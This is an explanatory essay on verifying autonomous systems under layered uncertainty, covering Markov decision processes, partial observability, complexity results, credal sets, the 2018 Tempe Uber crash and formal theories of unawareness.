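# Verifying Autonomous Decisions Under Layered Uncertainty: Uncertain Environments and Unknown Unknowns

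## What is uncertain when a machine decides on its own?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that receives a goal from people and works out how to reach it with little human intervention. Examples include driverless cars and systems that inspect mines, follow underwater pipelines or explore space. Verification is the process of determining whether a system meets a stated set of requirements. Both definitions follow *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024), by Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, which sets out the consensus of a working group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). According to the paper, the reason for building autonomous systems is also one reason they are hard to verify. Designers use autonomy where they cannot predict the circumstances a system will face or program a response to each variation, and those variations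 are also too numerous to test exhaustively.

Autonomy differs from automation. A robot in an assembly plant may work all day without help, but the plant strictly controls what it can encounter, and engineers can therefore predict each of its decisions in advance. Leahy and colleagues count such a robot as automated. Autonomy does not depend on intelligence, since a fairly simple machine can be autonomous in complicated surroundings. Here, a machine "decides" when its software selects one of several possible actions, which need not imply that it has a mind.

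A driverless car on a city street at night detects an object on the road ahead, but the outline is unclear. The object may be an empty plastic bag or a person. The car must brake hard or drive on, and there is no time for a human to step in. If it brakes for a bag, a vehicle behind may run into it and injure the passengers needlessly. If it drives on and the object is a person, it may kill them.

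Verification cannot start until somebody has written down what the right decision would be, and each such statement is a requirement. One example from Leahy and colleagues is "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". In the night scene, applying this requirement depends entirely on whether the car has seen a pedestrian. Another example limits the number of accidents per million hours of driving in daylight on major highways. Nobody can check that limit directly without putting unverified cars on the road for a long time to collect the data. Engineers therefore normally break it down into requirements on the sensors, brakes and control software that, taken together, should keep accidents below the limit.

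Engineers also cannot check the car in every street it may drive through, so they often work on a model, a simplified description of the system and its surroundings that keeps only what matters for the requirement. They can prove results about the model mathematically or run many thousands of simulations without endangering anyone, but the results apply directly only to the model. As *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes, many precise requirements guarantee certain properties on the assumption that others hold. For example, engineers might assume a minimum grip between tyre and road and guarantee that the car stops within the distance its headlights reach, but this guarantee would not hold on ice, where there is less grip than assumed.

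Many such assumptions concern the place and time of operation. The automotive industry calls the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work its operational design domain. The domain can restrict the weather, region, time of day and road features. A company that excludes night driving from the domain does not have to verify how the system drives at night, but a person or another system must then keep the car off the road after dark. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their vehicles drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

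### Markov decision processes

The standard model for a series of decisions under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and, usually, rewards. A state describes the situation in enough detail for the purpose. For example, a car at a certain speed with a person a certain distance ahead is one state, and the same car with a bag ahead is another. In each state the system can take certain actions, such as braking or driving on. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. In the notation of *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and for any given s and a these probabilities add up to one. They depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the system reached that state. A reward is a number assigned to taking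 a certain action in a certain state. Designers would assign a large negative reward to driving on towards a person.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, state the usual goal as finding the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of γᵗrₜ over all time steps t, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor of at most one. If γ is below one, later rewards count for less. For safety questions, a property that either holds or fails is often more natural than a reward. One such property is that the car reaches the end of the street without hitting anyone. The verifier then has to show that the car's policy keeps the probability of failure below the required limit.

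*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, justifies using probabilities on the grounds that sensor measurements are noisy, actuation is imperfect, and the environment may change in ways that nobody can model exactly or anticipate. Noise and imperfect actuation fit well into a Markov decision process, but unanticipated changes do not, because the process assigns transition probabilities only to states that somebody has listed, and these already sum to one, leaving no probability for an unlisted state.

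The transition probabilities describe aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance variation and which more knowledge would not remove. In an example from Badings and colleagues, a car accelerates repeatedly with the same force but does not reach the same speed every time. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more knowledge can reduce it. In their example of this, engineers know only that a car's mass is between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, and weighing the car more accurately narrows the range. Badings and colleagues argue that if the engineers have no information about which masses are more likely, they have no justification for treating the mass as a matter of chance. With that information, they can use probabilities to represent epistemic uncertainty as well.

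The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on the model. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) points out that modellers usually choose whether to describe a thing with probabilities, and that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given choice of model. For a car with poor night vision, whether the person on the road steps forward or back is a matter of chance. A better camera might reduce that uncertainty by showing which way the person is leaning.

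### Three layers

Even if the designers have given the car a good Markov decision process for night driving, its software cannot observe the state directly. A bag and a crouching person may produce much the same faint signal. A partially observable Markov decision process accounts for this by adding a set of possible observations to the model, along with the probability of each observation in each state. The software keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state given all observations and actions so far, and updates it after every new reading. As the car gets closer, the belief may move from "probably a bag" to "probably a person". The first layer of uncertainty is about which state the world is in. Together with the randomness in what happens next, it makes up environment uncertainty.

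A belief of this kind is only as good as the probabilities behind it, and those are usually estimates, such as how often people cross this street away from the crossings or how well the road grips after rain. The second layer is uncertainty about which of the listed models is right. Badings and colleagues describe two ways to represent it. An uncertain Markov decision process replaces the fixed transition probabilities with a set of possible ones, most commonly by giving a range for each. A multiple-environment Markov decision process is a finite list of complete models with the same states and actions but different transitions, for example one for a dry road and one for an icy road. An outcome that is possible in one model may be impossible in another. Badings and colleagues note that this layer matters in practice because the best policy is usually highly sensitive to small changes in the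 probabilities. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a literature survey, likewise concludes that incomplete knowledge of a model limits prediction, verification and confidence in the controller.

More data can shrink this second layer if the true environment is among the models considered. Badings and colleagues make this assumption, known as realisability, when they treat the layer as reducible. The third layer is the uncertainty that remains when nobody can vouch for the assumption, because the set of models may leave something out.

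Gansch and Adee, who work at the engineering company Bosch, explain the difference with a small universe of two planets. If the planets are lumpy and an astronomer's equations treat them as points, the predictions are somewhat off, and a better description of the mass would improve them. If there is also a third planet, the equations have no term for it, and measuring the other two more exactly will not add one, so the astronomer has to write a new model. Gansch and Adee call the first case epistemic uncertainty and the second ontological uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, they treat the first as a matter of a model's accuracy and the second as a matter of its correctness, though they concede that the boundary is blurred. In the night scene, the object might be the raised edge of a hole in the road. If no state in the model contains a hole, further readings will tend to push the belief towards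 whichever listed state fits them best.

Engineers also distinguish known unknowns from unknown unknowns. A known unknown is a question in the model whose answer is missing, so the first and second layers both consist of known unknowns. An unknown unknown is a relevant possibility that the model does not contain. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase famous at a news briefing on Iraq in February 2002, but it was already common in American defence procurement by the late 1960s. At that time, Lieutenant General William Bunker sorted the technical problems of new weapons into known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and the industry shortened the latter to "unk-unks".

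An older distinction depends on whether uncertainty can be measured. In his 1921 book *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot. A car that may meet a bag or a person faces risk in this sense if the frequency of each is well established. If nobody can put a number on the two possibilities, it faces uncertainty, even though both are on the list. Knight did not say whether people under uncertainty know the set of possible events, though he seems to have supposed that they do. Hansen's Nobel lecture in economics, *Uncertainty Outside and Inside Economic Models* (2013), is closer to the three layers. Hansen separates risk, where a given model assigns the probabilities, from ambiguity, where one does not know which of a family of models to use, and adds scepticism about the specification of the model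 itself.

Environment uncertainty together with doubt about whether one's knowledge of the environment is right and complete is layered uncertainty.

### Two knowers

What is unknown depends on whose knowledge we mean. Hansen distinguishes the researcher outside an economic model from the investors inside it, who face uncertainty of their own. Autonomous systems need a similar distinction between the running system and the people who design and verify it. Calling something unknown to the car means only that the car's software has no representation of it.

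Writers often do not specify who lacks the knowledge, and they do not all mean the same party. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 2* uses "uncertainty in the environment" to describe how familiar the developers are with the place of deployment, and expressly not how the system perceives it. In the Future of Life Institute project abstract *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, "unknown unknowns" are aspects of the environment that the AI agent does not model. Leahy and colleagues use the same phrase for things that people did not anticipate or understand at the time of design and validation.

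On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software struck and killed a woman crossing the road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the software could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. For about five seconds, the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever it chose vehicle or bicycle, it predicted that she would travel in the same direction as the car, in the neighbouring lane.

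Every driver knows that people cross roads where they should not, but the software's model did not include this possibility. It was therefore an unknown unknown for the system, though the people who built it knew of the possibility, or at least could have listed it.

The car also has information that its designers lacked. On a given night, its sensors register where the object is and how fast the car is approaching it. Months earlier, the designers could not know either of these, so they had to verify a policy for every state the car might encounter.

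A possibility that is missing from the software and that none of the designers has thought of is even harder to handle. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1* ranks uncertainty on a scale from a lack of knowledge that one is aware of, through a lack of awareness, to an inability to gain awareness. The position on this scale affects what a check can do. A reviewer who reads through the car's list of states may notice that jaywalkers are missing, but will not find a possibility that the reviewer has not thought of either. Logicians and economists have built formal theories of this condition, called unawareness.

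### The diagnosis

Leahy and colleagues write that the uncertainties about a system's environment are obvious, but that combined with "our own uncertainties about this knowledge" they can produce a "dauntingly complex context" in which the system has to decide. They list this among the unsolved issues in verifying decision-making. A reason they give elsewhere in the paper is that engineers often verify requirements against models, and nobody can model an aspect of the environment that nobody knows about, so the designer has to rely on expectations about what could happen. The *Proceedings of the IEEE* accepted the paper in January 2026 under a new title, *Open-world verification*.

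This is the judgement of specialists, not a theorem or an experimental result. Their strongest wording, "an unsolved problem", also comes from a sentence about opaque AI components inside the system, so part of the difficulty they describe would remain even in familiar surroundings. Farrell and colleagues similarly conclude that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved" because of the uncertainty that arises when people deploy sophisticated reasoning in complex environments. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, since three of the nine authors (Dennis, Fisher and Logan) also took part in the workshop behind that report. In *Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Redfield, Mullins and colleagues (2026) reported in June that an IEEE guide to the subject was approaching completion after six years of work. An overview paper, *IEEE Guide for Verification of Autonomous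 Systems* (2026), explains why full verification is hard.

Leahy and colleagues equate "our own uncertainties about this knowledge" with unknown unknowns, but those are only the third layer of uncertainty. Designers may have both a dry-road model and an icy-road model and still not know which one applies tonight. Measuring grip could show which model applies, but it would not help with a hazard missing from both. They also refer to uncertainties "in combination" without working out how they combine. A verifier needs to know whether the uncertainties can be handled one at a time or whether each changes how the others affect the decision.

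## Why are several kinds of uncertainty harder together than apart?

Suppose that in the night scene, we assign a loss of 1,000 to hitting a person, 0 to driving over a bag, and 5 to braking hard, because a vehicle behind may run into the car. Suppose also that braking always saves the person. If p is the probability that the object is a person, driving on has an expected loss of 1,000p, so the car should brake whenever p is above 0.005. With p = 0.002, driving on has an expected loss of 2 and is the better choice. The decision is easy as long as 0.002 is the right probability, even though the car does not know what the object is.

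Suppose instead that the engineers know only that p lies between 0.001 and 0.008, perhaps because counts from different streets disagree. The expected loss from driving on is then between 1 and 8. An engineer who takes the midpoint gets 4.5 and lets the car drive on, while one who plans for the worst case gets 8 and has it brake. They agree on the facts and differ only in their decision rule. A verifier cannot call either action wrong until the requirements specify which rule to use.

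If the object is the raised edge of a hole, neither figure applies. The range for p assumes the object is either a person or a bag, and nobody has assigned a value to the harm of hitting a hole at speed or worked out whether braking would help.

### Two doubts that matter only together

The car can also take another reading before it decides. After action a and observation z, its new belief in state s′ is

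b′(s′) = O(s′, z) · Σₛ P(s, a, s′) b(s) / N,

where O(s′, z) is the probability of observing z in state s′, and N is the number that makes the beliefs add up to one. For a single look at an object that does not move, this is Bayes' rule: the software multiplies the probability of each possibility by the chance that it would produce this reading, and then rescales.

Suppose the camera reports a flat outline, which a bag produces 60% of the time and a person 20%. The probability p that the object is a person then falls from 0.002 to about 0.0007, and the expected loss from driving on is 0.7. Now suppose the engineers doubt the camera, because in the dark a person may be just as likely as a bag to produce a flat outline. At worst, the reading is useless, p stays at 0.002, and driving on is still the better choice. If they instead trust the camera but doubt the starting value of p, which may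 be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.008, the reading lowers p to at most about 0.0027, so the expected loss from driving on is at most 2.7.

Neither doubt alone changes the decision, even for an engineer who plans for the worst case. With both doubts, the worst case is a starting figure of 0.008 and a useless reading. The loss from driving on is then 8, and the engineer has the car brake. A reviewer who checked one doubt at a time, holding the other figure at its best estimate, would have approved the decision to drive on each time.

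### Partial observation and its complexity

A real car makes many decisions in a row, and its policy must cover every belief it may reach. Computer scientists measure how hard such a policy is to find by how the required time or memory grows with the size of the model. A computer can solve problems in the class P in time that grows as a polynomial of their size, which usually counts as tractable. For problems in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but finding one may take far longer. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Nobody has proved that the three classes differ, though most computer scientists expect they do.

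*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), shows that finding the best policy is in P if the system observes the state fully, NP-complete if it observes nothing, and PSPACE-complete if it observes the state partially. Partial observation makes the problem harder than no observation because the plan needs a branch for every sequence of observations that may arrive, whereas a plan without observations is a single list of actions. Two possible observations per step give over a million sequences after twenty steps. The paper also shows that an efficient program on board most likely cannot carry out the optimal policy, even if the designers allow any amount of computation beforehand.

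Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) prove in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that, unless some of these classes coincide, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a nearly optimal policy for every model. They add that fast algorithms will still do well on many models, but without a guarantee. These results concern the search for a policy. A computer can evaluate an existing policy that uses little memory against a given model fairly quickly, so the verifier's task is easier than the designer's as long as the model is right.

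Some versions of the problem are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve them in every case. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) notes that one of these is whether any policy can reach a given discounted reward when the system runs forever (a POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process). This matters less in practice than it may seem, because the algorithms in *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) compute upper and lower bounds that can be brought as close to the best achievable reward as needed. We can eventually tell from the bounds whether the required reward is achievable, unless it exactly equals the best achievable reward.

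Undecidability is more of an obstacle for requirements that must hold with probability one over unlimited time, such as "from some point on, the system never enters a bad state again". In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) trace the difficulty to lost information that accumulates. Recording only which states are possible, without their probabilities, gives a finite model but can give the wrong answer. In their two-state example, the system is certain to end up in the bad state, but no signal ever shows this. The record therefore always lists both states as possible, and one way of scoring it counts the requirement as met.

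The shortcut works for large classes of models in which the true state is certain to become known again and again, as when a car passes a surveyed landmark and recovers its exact position. But this can take a long time. In one construction, a model with 22 states needs more than a million steps before its state can become known. Some parts of a car's state, such as what a pedestrian intends, may never become fully known. According to *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013), even if the system is limited to a finite memory, as every real machine is, it is undecidable in general whether it can reach a goal with more than a given probability.

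### Several models at once

All these results assume that the designers have the right model. In the 2025 paper, Bovy and colleagues drop this assumption and consider a finite list of possible models, as when several experts disagree about how to model an endangered bird population. If the designers can put a probability on each expert's model, they can include the true model's index in the hidden state, which gives a larger but otherwise ordinary partially observable process. Ten yes-or-no doubts about the model give 1,024 versions of it, so a process with 1,000 states grows to about a million. Without these probabilities, the designers can look for the policy whose worst performance across the models is best.

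According to the 2026 paper, whether this makes the problem harder depends on what the system observes. The table gives the complexity of finding the best policy over a limited number of steps. In the three middle rows, the possible models differ only in what the system observes.

| What the system observes | One known model | Several possible models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |
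| The full state, through a unique label | P | PSPACE-complete |
| The state, at a rate that is the same everywhere | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| The state, at a rate that depends on the state | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Any partial observations | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The second row has the largest jump. Each state produces its own label, but the designers do not know which of several codebooks links labels to states. A label that means "person" in one codebook and "bag" in another no longer identifies the state, and the proof uses this to recreate partial observation from full observation. In the third row, a camera drops frames at an unknown rate that is the same whatever is in front of it. The designers can plan for the highest drop rate, since seeing more never hurts. This no longer works if the camera misses dark objects more often than bright ones by an unknown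 amount. In the last row, a list of models leaves the class unchanged because the problem was already PSPACE-complete.

Designers must also say whether an unknown probability is fixed or may change. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a delivery drone. A dented blade makes it drift with an unknown but constant probability, whereas wind makes the probability change over time. The paper proves that these two assumptions can lead to different best values under partial observation, although in certain models with full observation they give a policy the same worst-case value. Published methods often adopt one assumption without stating it, as the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also notes, so two engineers can analyse the same drone with the same probability ranges and get different guarantees.

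### What one surprising reading means

Suppose the drone suddenly drifts two metres to the left. If a gust caused the drift, the software should correct the course and carry on. If a dented blade caused it, the software should raise its estimate of the drift and recompute the route, because otherwise the errors will keep adding up on the same side. But a strap on the package may have caught on a branch. If the model doesn't include straps, no drift probability can describe the situation, and further corrections may pull the strap tighter, so the drone should stop relying on the model.

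A single reading rarely separates these cases. Say that gusts cause such a drift in 1% of readings, independently each time, that one drone in 1,000 has a dented blade, and that a dented blade causes it in half of all readings. After one such drift, Bayes' rule gives a 5% chance of a dent. After two in a row the chance is 71%, and after three it is over 99%. If the real cause is the strap and the strap produces the same three readings, the software will be just as sure of a dent. More data made the wrong answer more certain, because the right one was not on the list. (Whether a model can hold a place for such a possibility is a question for the theory of unawareness.)

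Treating every surprise as a possible gap in the model doesn't work either, because noise also produces surprises. If a monitor takes ten readings a second and raises an alarm at any reading that noise alone would produce only once in 1,000 readings, it will raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds.

### From perception to planning

In older control systems, engineers can often handle sources of uncertainty one at a time. *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinto, 2023) describes how they use duplicate sensors against failures, worst-case timing analysis against delays, and strict development processes against software errors. This works in part because they can bound the physical variables the controller will encounter. Pinto argues that in an autonomous system, the gap between what sensors register and what those readings mean for the state of the environment is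 much wider, and designers often fill it with a model learned from data.

Errors in crossing that gap affect every later step. In the Tempe crash, the software gave the woman several labels, and with some of them it predicted that she would stay in the neighbouring lane, although she was crossing the road. Even a label that is usually right can do harm. Suppose a classifier puts the chance of a person at 0.006 and passes on only the most likely label, "bag". The planner then treats that chance as zero and drives on, although 0.006 would have been enough to make it brake.

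Passing on the probability helps only if it is accurate. If the classifier reports a probability of 0.002 that each object in a group is a person, but 0.008 of them are people, the planner will compute a cost of 2 for driving on when the true cost is 8. An engineer testing the planner alone would find no fault, because it chose correctly for the probability it received. The classifier would also do well on a test of its labels, because "bag" was right more than 99% of the time.

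Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, therefore argue that a module's measure of uncertainty is meaningful only in terms of how later modules use it. They start from a requirement on the whole system, P(C(u) > c) < α, which means that the probability of the final control command u having a cost C above a limit c must be less than α. They then derive a requirement on the earlier module's uncertainty measure from this system requirement and the behaviour of the later modules. They apply the method to a driving system, using recorded traffic from Boston and Singapore, and to a system that detects intruding aircraft on runways.

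The driving system shows why the choice of measure matters. Its forecasting module outputs several possible movements for another road user, each with a probability and a spread. Deglurkar and colleagues consider two measures: the spread of the most likely movement and the uncertainty about which movement will occur. For a pedestrian at the kerb, the forecast may have little uncertainty about the path she would take if she crossed, but a lot about whether she will cross. The spread would then be small, and a planner that used only this measure would treat the forecast as reliable.

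### Doubt about a proof

Engineers may be able to prove that, in their model, a policy keeps the risk of an accident below one in a million, but somebody still has to judge how likely the model is to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this doubt does to small probabilities. Let X be the accident and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. The report of a proof gives only P(X | A), the risk if the argument is sound. The risk that matters is

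P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

Suppose a proof puts the risk of an accident at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its model is wrong, and a 1% risk of an accident if it is. The case where the model is right adds 0.00000099 to the total risk, and the case where it is wrong adds 0.0001. The total is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the proven figure, and about 99% of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. If the engineers improve the proof until it gives one in a billion, the total falls by only about 1%. If they reduce the chance of a wrong model from 1% to 0.1%, it falls to about one in 91,000.

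The figure of 1% is only an illustration, but Ord and colleagues give reasons for not setting it close to zero. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals do. They also cite the nuclear test Castle Bravo of 1954, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight because the designers' model left out a reaction of lithium-7. Neither figure carries over directly to proofs about cars. The paper's division of an argument into theory, model and calculation is more useful here. If T, M and C mean that each of these holds up, then

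P(T, M, C) = P(T) P(M | T) P(C),

assuming that errors of calculation are independent of the rest. Software that checks every step of a proof can bring P(C) close to one, but it leaves P(M | T) where it was.

The hardest term to estimate is P(X | ¬A), the risk if the argument fails. Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, an influential analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance that it would produce dangerous "strange matter" at less than two in a billion per year. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument left out a selection effect. If such collisions destroyed planets, the only observers able to study the question would be on planets that had happened to survive. Their corrected calculation gave a risk of less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw in the original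 argument had not hidden a danger. A model of a street may likewise be wrong in ways that never cause an accident. Ord and colleagues allow for this by asking whether a model is adequate for its purpose, not whether it is correct in every detail.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt about an argument may lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it, but when the stated risk is extremely small, almost any other value is higher. Some doubt always remains, they say, but a second, independent argument reduces it. Two proofs about a car therefore help little if they come from the same model, since both fail if the model is wrong.

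The legal paper *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes the physicist Lisa Randall as saying that a prediction of low risk is meaningless if the uncertainty in its assumptions is much greater. That claim is stronger than the formula supports. If the risk without any proof would have been 1%, the proof has reduced it a hundredfold, to 0.01%, which is a meaningful reduction even though the remaining risk is higher than one in a million.

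### Averaging the layers into one probability

For a single decision with fixed costs, the formula removes the difficulty for a Bayesian who can put a probability on each state, each model and each failure of the argument. The Bayesian can average them into one number and decide on that basis. The expected cost of driving on is 1,000p for any given p, so when p itself is uncertain, the expected cost is 1,000 times its mean, however widely p is spread around that mean.

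Uncertainty about a system's failure rate matters over a series of decisions that share the same error. Suppose one system is known to fail in 1% of decisions, while another has a 10% chance of being a system that fails in 10% of decisions and otherwise never fails. Both have a 1% chance of failing in any one decision, and both are expected to fail once in 100 decisions. But the probability of five or more failures in those 100 decisions is about 0.3% for the first system and about 10% for the second.

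The variance of the number of failures shows where the difference comes from. For n decisions with an uncertain failure rate of mean m and variance v, it is

n m(1 − m) + n(n − 1) v.

When the rate is certain, v is zero and only the first term remains. With the uncertain rate, v is 0.0009, and the variance over 100 decisions rises from 0.99 to 9.9. The second term grows roughly with the square of n, so it makes up most of the variance in a large fleet of cars that all run the same software.

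A careful Bayesian gets all of this right by keeping the two possible rates separate until the end. The mistake is to replace them with 1% too early and then treat the decisions as independent. Keeping them separate also helps in operation, because the second system's first failure proves that its rate is 10%. An operator who then withdraws it suffers at most one failure, and the chance of that failure is 10%. The first system has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 decisions, and the operator learns nothing new from a failure. Monitoring can therefore make a shared error less dangerous than independent errors, although it is more dangerous when nobody watches for it.

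The averages still depend on where the probabilities come from. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a card deck. The chance of drawing the ace of spades is one in 52 if the deck is complete and standard, but an unknown deck may have missing cards, duplicates or jokers. A Bayesian must choose prior probabilities for all the possible decks, and with little data the answer depends heavily on that choice. The paper objects that the resulting single probability can look the same whether it reflects weak evidence or none.

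### Sets of probabilities and their critics

The paper proposes second-order measures, which describe uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A credal set is one such measure. It contains the probability distributions that the evidence does not rule out, and the range from 0.001 to 0.008 is a simple example. Another measure, the random set, assigns weight to groups of outcomes, so that evidence for "person or animal" need not be divided between the two. The paper reports that, on a standard collection of small images, such methods recognised unfamiliar pictures better than Bayesian and ensemble methods did. This is a position paper by advocates of the approach, and the comparison does not show that a vehicle using these measures would make better decisions. The paper also concedes that Bayesian models with priors over priors could answer some of its objections, though they would need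 a lot of computation.

A credal set does not by itself determine a decision. Manchingal and colleagues mention that one can reduce it to a single probability by taking its centre of mass. For the car this gives 0.0045, so the car drives on, as it would for a Bayesian who had averaged from the start. The decision no longer depends on how much the engineers did not know, although the set still records it.

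If the engineers use the worst case instead, the set does affect the decision, though the result is closer to a Bayesian one than it may appear. For a finite list of models, the best worst-case reward equals the best reward against the least favourable probabilities over those models, a theorem that Bovy and colleagues use in their 2026 proofs. In the car example, suppose one model has p = 0.001 and another has p = 0.008. Braking is best for any Bayesian who gives the second model a weight of at least four sevenths (about 0.57), while the midpoint rule gives it 0.50. The two engineers who disagreed about braking could therefore describe their dispute as being about whether that weight should be 0.50 or 0.57.

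Worst-case reasoning can also combine values that never occur together. Many algorithms let every uncertain probability take its worst value independently. Bovy and colleagues (2025) warn that this can be overly conservative when the uncertainty is over a list of whole models. A car might then plan for the poor grip of an icy road and the fast traffic of a dry one at the same time.

A further criticism is that new information can make a credal set wider, an effect called dilation. Suppose p is exactly 0.002, and a new sensor has a warning light that shows red for a person and green for a bag, or the reverse. Nobody knows which wiring it has or how likely either is. Before the light comes on, driving on has an expected loss of 2, and the car should drive on. Once the light shows either colour, the object is certainly a person under one wiring and certainly a bag under the other. The range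 for p then runs from zero to one, and the car brakes under the worst-case rule, although it should have driven on without looking. A Bayesian who gives both wirings equal weight keeps p at 0.002 and avoids this, but only by assuming something about the wiring that nobody knows.

Averages and credal sets both assign probability only to listed outcomes. Engineers can add "something else" to the list and give it a probability or a range. But to choose between braking and driving on, they also need to know how bad each action would turn out if "something else" happened, and they cannot work that out for an outcome nobody has described.

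## Can a model include what nobody has thought of?

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage describes a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage called a simplified decision problem like this a small world. Its two states, a good egg or a rotten one, leave out nearly everything else about the kitchen, but each stands for a large set of more detailed states in what he called the grand world. He thought that nobody could plan for the grand world as a whole, and that choosing a suitable small world takes judgement and experience. He could give no general rules for making that choice.

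A small world can leave out detail and still cover every possibility. The engineers in the night scene could make their list of states complete by using "a person" and "not a person", and the raised edge of a hole would then count as "not a person". But because they were thinking of bags, they would have assigned a loss of 0 to driving on in that state, which is wrong for hitting a hole.

The engineers' condition is unawareness, which Schipper (2014) describes in *Unawareness* as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Someone who lacks information does not know which event has occurred, while someone who is unaware of an event may never have thought of it.

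### The 1998 theorem

In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) asked whether the usual mathematical model of knowledge can describe an unaware person. In one of their examples, someone contracts to have a house built without foreseeing that city regulations rule out the planned driveway.

The model starts from a set Ω of all states of the world. An event is a set of states, so "there is a hole" is the set of all states that contain a hole. K(E) is the set of states in which a person knows that E has occurred, U(E) is the set of states in which the person is unaware of E, and ¬E is the set of states outside E. The simplest version of the argument uses four conditions.

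| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Somebody unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that they do not know it | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E) |
| KU introspection | Nobody knows that they are unaware of a specific event E | K(U(E)) = ∅ |
| AU introspection | Somebody unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it | U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) |
| Necessitation | Everybody knows whatever is true in every state | K(Ω) = Ω |

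KU introspection still lets people know that there is something they have not thought of. They just cannot know which event it is.

Suppose that in some state an engineer is unaware of holes. By AU introspection, she is also unaware of being unaware of them. If we apply plausibility to that, she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of holes. But by KU introspection, "she does not know that she is unaware of holes" is true in every state, and by necessitation she knows whatever is true in every state. She would therefore both know this and not know it, so there is no state in which she is unaware of holes. The same holds for any other event. In symbols,

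U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

Necessitation is the obvious condition to question, since it implies that the engineer knows truths about things she has never thought of. Dekel and colleagues also tried a weaker condition, that anybody who is aware of an event knows obvious truths about it, such as "if there is a hole, there is a hole". In a standard model, every obvious truth corresponds to the same event, Ω. The other three conditions already imply that somebody who is unaware of even one event does not know Ω. By the weaker condition, this person is then unaware of every event and so knows nothing.

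The theorem has critics. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that a truly unaware person's knowledge violates necessitation, so necessitation cannot be a reason to reject the standard model. The paper proposes a revised version of the model that leaves room for unawareness. But any standard model that keeps the other three conditions must also give up the weaker condition, because that proof does not use full necessitation. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that we have no reason to think standard models cannot represent two of them. The dispute is partly about what "aware" means. The notion that matters most for verification is whether a possibility appears in anybody's model at all.

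### Several vocabularies

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions behind standard models. The first, "real states", is that each statement is either true or false in every state. The second is that whether a person knows a statement depends only on the set of states in which it is true. They find dropping the first at least as natural as dropping the second, because the same states serve as both the analyst's description of the world and the person's own, and a person's own description should not contain things the person has never thought of.

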